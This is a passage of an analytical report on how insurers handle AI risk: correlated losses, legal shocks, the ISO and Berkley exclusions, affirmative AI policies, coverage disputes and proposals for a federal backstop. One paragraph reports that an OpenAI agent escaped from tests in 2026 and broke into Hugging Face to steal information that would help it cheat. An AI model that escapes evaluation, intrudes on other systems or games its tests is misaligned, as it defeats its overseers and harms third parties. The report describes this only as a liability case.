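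AI also makes existing crimes more effective, through more convincing phishing and faster discovery of software flaws. Of the mechanisms, this one most clearly matches recorded incidents, namely the deepfake frauds, and it mainly affects cyber and crime insurance. Losses accumulate because every policyholder becomes easier to attack. If each firm's yearly risk in the example rose from 1% to 2%, the insurer would expect to pay $20 million after setting premiums to cover $10 million. It could raise prices at the next renewal, whereas after a sudden $1 billion loss that would be too late.

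The same tools help defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and gave companies that run critical infrastructure early access so they could repair their systems. Mozilla used it on Firefox and shipped 423 security fixes that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Insurers could see more successful attacks until companies install the fixes, and fewer afterward.

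A legal shock is a ruling or enforcement action that exposes many companies to claims over a widespread practice. For example, if a court ruled that California's wiretapping law covers website chatbots, 1,000 retailers that had each unlawfully recorded 200 conversations could together face $1 billion in demands, at $5,000 per violation. The type of insurance affected would depend on the practice. A ruling on hiring software would lead to employment practices claims, while one on training data might affect media or technology liability policies.

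The 150 suits in RAND's data over intellectual property and AI training could also produce a legal shock, but few companies train large models. Ryan and colleagues say that litigation is shifting from developers to deployers, which would mean one ruling could affect many more policyholders. Rapid software updates reduce the danger from a technical flaw, but a company that replaces a chatbot can still face claims over what the old one did.

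*Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes interactions among AI agents in its own list of causes. Two companies' purchasing agents might respond to each other's orders until both had bought far too much, much as trading programs have caused sudden crashes in share prices. Each agent could be working as designed, so it might be unclear whose insurer should pay. So far these interactions have produced odd behaviour but no catastrophic loss.

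An OpenAI agent was one of the systems that escaped from tests in the summer of 2026. It broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal information that would help it cheat. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that a victim's cyber policy may cover such an attack even though the intruder was software. The agent's operator can't count on its own cyber policy to cover its liability, and an errors and omissions policy would generally require a wrongful act by the operator. An insurer that covered both companies could receive claims from each.

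### How large the loss could be

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a worst case in which an AI disaster causes about $100 billion in direct damage and costs the US economy several trillion dollars over five years. The larger figure assumes that insurers withdraw cover, companies stop adopting AI and investors lose confidence. Rosanes notes that the $100 billion is a risk scenario, not a forecast, so an insurer would still need to estimate the scenario's probability before using it to set prices.

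The argument for the larger figure relies on comparisons with modelled cyber disasters and the attacks of 11 September 2001. After the attacks, insurers excluded terrorism, and airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions of their loans. This supports the idea that withdrawing cover can spread the damage, but it gives much less support to the size of the estimate. In 2026 dollars, the paper's estimate of the attacks' total cost is about $150 billion, or about 2.7 times the $56 billion in direct loss of life and property. In the AI scenario, even $2 trillion of lost output would be 20 times the direct damage. Federal help limited the damage after 2001, but that may not explain such a large difference.

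An employee of the AIUC led the paper, and the company sells the kind of insurance the paper recommends. The paper is more than a sales document because its many other contributors come from AI developers, universities and rival insurers, though it states that they don't necessarily endorse all its claims.

CyberCube has a commercial interest as well, because it sells risk models to insurers. Laux and colleagues group possible events into six families: legal exposure from a model's design, bad output, bad automated decisions, physical harm, deliberate exploitation, and failures in the AI supply chain. Their examples of bad output include a report for the Australian government, priced at about A$440,000, which Deloitte partly refunded after AI invented some of the sources. Cases like this show that the types of harm are real, but most of the examples in the first three families involve a single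 company, so they are weak evidence that many companies would suffer losses together.

The broker Aon thinks the insurance industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million to $500 million. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who contributed to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, described a different danger, "aggregated, systemic, correlated" losses, according to Rosanes. If 10,000 policyholders each lost $50,000, the total would also be $500 million. An insurer can cap a single large loss by setting a policy limit, but it can't easily cap the total from thousands of smaller claims if it doesn't know which customers share a model. Aon earns money by arranging insurance, so it also benefits when companies worry about these losses.

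### Reasons to doubt the warnings

Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) lends some support to the suspicion that the warnings are meant to sell new AI policies. It notes that these policies are narrow and often cover risks that older policies may already cover. PYMNTS reports that Rajiv Dattani, an AIUC co-founder, replied that large companies were holding back from AI because of their legal liabilities. Even if he is right about demand, that doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

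Cyber specialists quoted in Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* thought widespread catastrophic losses directly linked to AI were unlikely in the near term. Many companies still used agents only in limited or experimental ways. Loughran and Jones describe a related view of AI as "normal technology", which spreads slowly enough for insurers to learn its dangers. That view was more reassuring before most businesses had AI in operation. However, using a chatbot to draft letters creates much less exposure than letting an agent make payments.

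Insurers have also withstood large cyber events. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and insurers kept selling cyber cover afterwards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates the US losses at tens of billions of dollars. The paper forecasts that catastrophes in the low tens of billions would strain the private market without exceeding its capacity.

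The CrowdStrike figure is an economic loss, however, and insurers pay only for the part their policies cover. An AI failure might also be harder to reverse than a bad update, especially if agents had already sent payments or deleted data. The cyber record is therefore good evidence that insurers can withstand a large outage, but weaker evidence that they could withstand an event in which many agents take harmful actions.

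### Who would pay beyond the insurers' limit

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that. It suggests a government backstop (a promise to pay losses above an agreed amount) for events such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, AI-assisted biological attacks, or loss of control over an advanced system. Private insurers would still cover losses such as a wrong refund or an ordinary deepfake fraud.

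Its model is the Price-Anderson Act, which governs US nuclear accidents. Conventional insurers cover about the first $500 million, nuclear companies together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. If an AI scheme used the same amounts, the government would cover $86.5 billion of a $100 billion disaster. CSIS also proposes a layered federal backstop for correlated AI losses, modelled on Price-Anderson. Congress would introduce it in stages.

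A backstop could make AI companies less careful, because taxpayers would bear the largest losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that governments already tend to rescue critical industries after a disaster, so they may as well agree terms beforehand and require premiums and safety measures in return. The outcome depends on how good those terms are. The paper says that Price-Anderson has earned the government modest net revenue, but it calls the federal terrorism insurance programme a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has made those it protects less careful (moral hazard).

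Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes a more limited use of the terrorism programme. Federal officials already require insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants a similar exercise for severe AI events. The estimates would involve much guesswork, but officials could compare them across insurers before committing public money.

Private money could cover part of the loss too. Investors in a catastrophe bond provide the full amount in advance and lose it if a specified disaster occurs. Providing all the money in advance makes the bonds expensive, and they supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI companies, which would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared research. Nuclear companies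 have a similar mutual. But an AI mutual would have few members, and if one attack worked against all their models, each member would have to help pay for the others' losses while facing its own.

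## How insurers have answered: silence, exclusion or cover

An insurer that fears thousands of claims from one faulty model can exclude AI from its policies, or explicitly cover it and cap what it will pay. RAND found that most insurers in the US admitted market have done neither.

### How RAND sorted the insurers

An insurer generally has to file the wording of an AI exclusion with state regulators before adding it to an admitted policy, usually through an electronic system called SERFF. Romanosky and Robinson read those filings. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, they identified from the wording which insurers exclude AI, and found that nobody had filed a standalone AI policy in the admitted market. They then inferred by elimination which insurers were silent on AI. An insurer can belong to different groups in different lines, for example if it excludes AI from its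 D&O policies but leaves its general liability policies unchanged.

Classifying insurers by elimination can put some in the wrong group. If RAND's search missed an exclusion, the insurer that filed it would count as silent. An insurer that filed an exclusion but never attached it to a policy would count as excluding AI, even though its customers' policies still don't mention AI. The method also can't distinguish insurers that have decided to keep paying for AI losses from those that haven't thought about them.

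RAND also describes insurers that expressly cover AI, including Munich Re and AXA XL, but admitted filings don't include all the cover on sale. Insurers in the nonadmitted market can sell unusual policies without filing the wording in each state, so new products often start there, as Coalition's deepfake endorsement did. A business that finds no AI policy among the admitted filings may still find one through a specialist broker. The nonadmitted market probably contains more exclusions too.

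RAND's broad finding that most policies neither cover nor exclude AI still looks sound. Gallagher, a broker that sees policies from both markets, reports the same. Exactly how many policies are silent is much less certain.

### The standard exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a Verisk subsidiary, writes standard wording that appears in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies. Its optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. The table follows Verisk's description of the three main forms in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

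| Form | Part of the policy it changes | What it removes when the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Completed operations cover pays for harm caused by finished work, such as a balcony that collapses a year after the builder has left.

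The broadest form, CG 40 47, defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses" such as text, images or code, according to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*. The definition plainly covers chatbots and image generators. It is less clear whether it covers software that only scores job applicants, because lawyers could argue over whether a score is a "response".

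The words "arising out of" may matter more than the definition. Suppose a builder asks a chatbot how much steel a balcony needs, does the rest of the job without AI, and the balcony later injures someone. The claim is for an injury, but it arises at least partly out of the chatbot's estimate. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, warns that a single AI estimate on an otherwise conventional job could make the exclusion apply to a later claim. Bloomberg Law contrasts this wording with exclusions of claims "for" a particular kind of loss, which need a closer link.

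W. R. Berkley, a large US commercial insurer, went further in 2025 with what National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* calls the first "absolute" AI exclusion. Berkley wrote it for D&O, errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability policies (the last cover people who manage employee benefit plans). It bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation could be enough to remove cover even if the company had used no AI.

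The Berkley wording also excludes claims over a company's AI policies, its staff training, its compliance with AI rules and its failure to notice that someone else's material came from an AI. It would remove cover for a shareholder suit like the one against GigaCloud over what the company had said about its AI. An ISO form on the same company's general liability policy would make no difference to that suit, because general liability insurance doesn't cover investors' losses anyway.

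### Where the figure of 2,369 comes from

Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to 31 July 2026, according to Rosanes. Of those, 2,369 (58%) were already in force. The records cover umbrella, package and errors and omissions policies as well as general liability. Bloomberg Law uses the same figure of 2,369, but describes it as the number of exclusions insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026.

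An insurer that files one form in 49 states and the District of Columbia would presumably create 50 state-level records, so about 82 such filings would account for all 4,078. More than 60 insurance groups have filed exclusions, according to Phillips (2026) in *Viewpoint*, and many groups own several insurers. The count therefore shows that exclusions have spread to every state except Minnesota, but not what fraction of insurers have filed them.

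A record in force means that the insurer may use the exclusion, not that a policy contains it. People in the industry told Insurance Insider for *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) that they seldom saw insurers use these exclusions, and that a filing allows an insurer to use the wording but does not oblige it to. AIG, one of the largest insurers to file, told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

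CSIS cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. Nobody has published the share of policies that exclude AI, which is easy to confuse with that approval rate or with the 80% of policies that contain ISO wording. RAND has no data on how many insurers adopted the ISO exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know either.

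Competition probably explains much of the restraint. Insurance Insider describes a softening market, in which insurers cut prices and widen cover to win business, and a customer who dislikes an exclusion can easily switch to a rival. Insurers in London have not followed the Americans. The Lloyd's Market Association, which drafts wording for insurers at Lloyd's of London, had received no request from them for an AI exclusion as of June.

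Those accounts are about six months old, and many commercial policies renew on 1 January. Insurers may use more of their filed exclusions in the coming renewals, especially after the summer's incidents with AI agents. One British underwriter told Insurance Insider that the existing US forms deal poorly with agents, and ISO confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions for agents.

Lam defends exclusions by arguing that an insurer without them might refuse to insure a business at all. A builder would rather lose cover for AI than its whole liability policy, but it would also want to buy the AI cover separately. Trades Coverage found no admitted standalone policy that would let contractors do so. By contrast, when ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance.

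### What affirmative policies insure

A small group of insurers sells the opposite, and the limits that three of them offer are public.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Errors by AI models | $50 million |
| Armilla | Poor performance, hallucinations (invented facts), inaccuracies and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| AIUC | Losses from AI agents | $50 million |

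Munich Re has sold its aiSure cover since 2018. The customer and the insurer agree on a target for accuracy or errors, and the policy pays when the model misses it. Hinton lists a wider range of losses that Munich Re will insure for developers and deployers, including bias, privacy violations, intellectual property claims and harmful content. Armilla, a managing general agent, writes its policies for two insurers at Lloyd's. Testudo's policy, launched in January 2026 for medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI, is triggered by a lawsuit instead of a missed performance target.

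Other insurers have added AI cover to existing policies. CFC put AI wording into seven of its product lines in June 2026. AXA XL's endorsement to its cyber policy covers poisoned training data, claims over the right to use training data, and violations of the European Union's AI Act. According to CSIS, the endorsement applies only to companies that develop or run their own generative models, so it does not cover a travel agency that rents a chatbot. The Geneva Association notes that such extensions typically come with sublimits or conditions.

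Cover of $50 million would be ample for most deployers, if they could get it at a reasonable price. A leading developer could need far more, since the Bartz settlement was thirty times that amount.

The conditions may be a bigger problem for deployers than the limits. Some AI policies insure only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model produces a given answer, so the second condition, read strictly, could exclude most of what a chatbot owner wants to insure. Under the first, a business would need to tell its insurer whenever a supplier replaced the model.

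Leung and colleagues treat their count of the risks these products cover as an upper bound, because product pages list cover for hallucinations without giving the contract's definition of the term.

### How a dispute over a silent policy would run

Suppose a man follows a shop chatbot's advice on mixing cleaning products, injures his lungs and sues the shop. The shop's general liability policy doesn't mention AI. The shop sends the complaint to its insurer, which compares the allegations with the policy's wording. The insurer might agree to pay for the shop's lawyers while reserving the right to refuse to pay damages later. If it refuses outright, either side can ask a court to declare whether the policy applies.

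The rules then favour the shop. PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reports that, in a dispute between Meta and its liability insurers, the court said a policyholder need only show that a claim may fall within the cover, while the insurer must prove that it cannot. Courts also commonly read unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it.

Meta faces thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram harm children, and its insurers asked a Delaware court to rule that they didn't have to defend it. Meta asked the court to wait until the main lawsuits were over, or to send the dispute to California, but the court refused. Judge Sheldon Rennie then ruled for the insurers. General liability policies cover injuries from an "occurrence", which essentially means an accident, and Rennie found that the lawsuits described deliberate acts, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for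 Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026).

Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm that represents policyholders, thinks Rennie read the word too narrowly. Most courts accept that a deliberate act can lead to an accident if nobody expected or intended the harm. A car maker designs its brakes deliberately, but its insurer still treats a brake failure as an accident. Meta's design choices were deliberate in the same sense, but the plaintiffs also say Meta wanted the heavy use that harmed them, so the comparison helps Meta less.

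The ruling is the closest guide so far to how a dispute over a silent AI policy might go, though it came from a trial court and concerned social media. It is most worrying for companies such as Character Technologies, whose critics say they designed chatbots to keep teenagers talking. The shop is in a better position because it had no reason to want its customer to mix bleach with acid.

A policy that never mentions AI may still not cover an AI claim, because the insurer could try to rely on other clauses. According to National Law Review, insurers already argue that policies exclude injury the customer "expected or intended", even when the software acted alone. Bloomberg Law advises businesses to worry more about old exclusions than about the new AI ones, because insurers can invoke broad wording on professional services, data or technology against an AI claim.

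### One defamation claim under three policies

Suppose a travel agency's chatbot tells customers that a rival agency is under investigation for keeping their deposits. This is false, and the rival sues for lost bookings. The travel agency spends $250,000 on lawyers and settles for $600,000, a total of $850,000. (All the figures are invented.)

Under a silent general liability policy, the travel agency has a good claim. Coverage B of the policy normally covers defamation, as My Construction Expert explains. It lists offences such as libel and doesn't require an accident, so the argument that defeated Meta would be of little use to the insurer. The insurer could point to the usual exclusion for statements that the policyholder knew to be false. The agency could reply that nobody there knew what the chatbot was saying, but that reply would be weaker if the agency left it running for a month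 after the rival complained. The insurer would probably pay most of the $850,000, perhaps after a dispute.

If the insurer had added CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 at the last renewal, the travel agency would probably have to pay the whole amount itself. Both forms exclude defamation claims arising out of generative AI, even when another company built the model. CG 35 08 alone would leave the claim covered, because it excludes only bodily injury and property damage.

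The travel agency could try to recover the money from the model's developer but would probably not get much. According to CSIS, developers' standard contracts typically cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. The large developers make an exception for intellectual property claims but not for defamation. If the travel agency had paid $6,000 in fees, it could recover at most that amount, or 0.7% of its loss.

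An affirmative policy might pay, depending on what triggers it. A policy for hallucinations, like Armilla's, looks like the best match, since the chatbot invented a fact. Testudo's would be triggered by the lawsuit, though a small travel agency may not qualify for it. If the policy had a performance target, the chatbot could libel the rival and still meet it. For example, if the policy allowed one wrong answer in 100 and the chatbot gave one in 250, the insurer would owe nothing, even if one of the wrong answers cost $850,000.

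In this case the silent policy could be worth more to the travel agency than a specialised one, and the agency would have paid nothing extra for it. But if the chatbot had promised 5,000 customers a refund the agency didn't owe, there would be no injury, damage or libel for general liability insurance to cover, and a specialised policy might be the only one that applied.

### Is silence a problem?

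RAND expects policies that don't mention AI to lead to more disputes, but lawyers for policyholders are more optimistic. Bloomberg Law notes that many older policies promise broad cover and contain no AI exclusion, and National Law Review expects the ordinary rules of interpretation to favour the insured. Both views could be right, since a travel agency could end up in a dispute with its insurer and win, though it might run out of money first. Adding an exclusion may only change what the two sides argue about, because no court has yet given a leading decision on AI exclusions, according to Insurance Journal.

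AIUC is more concerned about the insurers. According to Rosanes, it estimates that more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents is in silent cover, mainly in cyber, D&O, general liability and technology errors and omissions policies. Its report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describes the exposure as largely unpriced. The estimate covers only agents, and the exposure seems hard to measure precisely because insurers don't record which customers use agents.

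AIUC's term "unpriced" is too strong for small, frequent losses. If chatbots cause more negligence claims, an insurer's claims costs rise and it raises its prices, whether or not it knows the cause. Its prices would always lag by a year or two and would be the same for careful and careless users of AI, but it would collect some money for the risk. "Unpriced" is accurate for a rare event that hits thousands of customers at once, because nothing in past claims would have led the insurer to charge for it.

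CSIS worries more about exclusions. It argues that widespread exclusions would slow the adoption of AI, because businesses treat an activity they can't insure as practically forbidden. In the Geneva Association's survey of corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% said they needed AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it.

Businesses have adopted AI quickly with almost no express cover, and few seem to have lost their silent cover so far. Exclusions would probably hurt businesses most where a customer or lender demands proof of insurance, as large building clients often do. A contractor in that position might have to stop using AI for its estimates, while an office that uses a chatbot to draft letters has much less reason to stop.

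CSIS also cites a grid, adapted from work by the broker Aon, that compares 14 AI risks with eight lines of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. CSIS uses it to show that insurers are retreating from AI risks, but the Geneva Association published the grid in October 2025, before the ISO exclusions took effect. Many of the 90 are probably losses that the line never covered, with or without AI, such as patent infringement under a cyber policy.

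The choice between silence, exclusion and cover also affects how much insurers will know about AI losses in a few years. Insurers record claims under silent policies as ordinary negligence or fraud. Exclusions keep most AI losses out of the records, because customers who know they have no cover seldom file a claim. Only policies that expressly cover AI produce claims that insurers can count as AI losses and compare with a known number of customers. So far there are few such policies, and their wordings differ.

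### Advice for insurers, brokers and regulators

If RAND is right that policies that don't mention AI lead to disputes, insurers have a reason to state what they cover before a claim arrives. In 2019, Lloyd's required insurers to say clearly whether each policy covered cyber risk. Insurance Insider doubts that the same approach would work as neatly for AI. A ransomware attack is a distinct event, while AI output becomes part of a company's own advice, letters and hiring decisions. Insurers could still begin with the cases they can describe, such as libel by a chatbot.

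Brokers can check which endorsements arrived with the last renewal. Rosanes notes that large construction companies have risk managers who follow insurers' filings, but smaller ones depend on their broker. If an exclusion is unavoidable, Bloomberg Law suggests asking for a precise definition of AI, a closer causal link than "arising out of" requires, and exceptions that restore cover for particular claims. Brokers also need to read a client's policies together. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that insurers are narrowing AI cover in each line independently, so a loss may not be covered by any policy, even if each looked adequate on its own.

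CSIS has the most detailed proposals for governments. It wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to run an AI incident database modelled on the confidential system through which pilots report safety problems. It considers this its cheapest proposal and the one the others depend on. Confidential reports could include the failures that companies now settle quietly. CSIS expects the database to supply the missing data on frequency and severity, but the database would also need figures on costs and exposure to do that.

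It also asks the National Association of Insurance Commissioners to set up a working group with federal officials before insurers adopt a second generation of exclusions. State regulators see every admitted form, so they could require narrower definitions or ask insurers how many policies carry an exclusion. Asking for those numbers would be easy and would fill the gap in RAND's data. Regulators have less power over the nonadmitted market, where most of the new cover is.

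CSIS also proposes a federal backstop for catastrophic losses and licences for independent organisations that would check companies' AI systems against agreed standards. Insurers can't see how their customers use AI, and the checks are meant to solve that. They might help a large bank more than a travel agency, for which a check could cost more than the premium.

The history of cyber insurance suggests that insurers won't collect this information on their own. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, whose work CSIS cites, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make their customers more secure. They recommend that regulators require standardised data on AI incidents now rather than wait for insurers to collect it.
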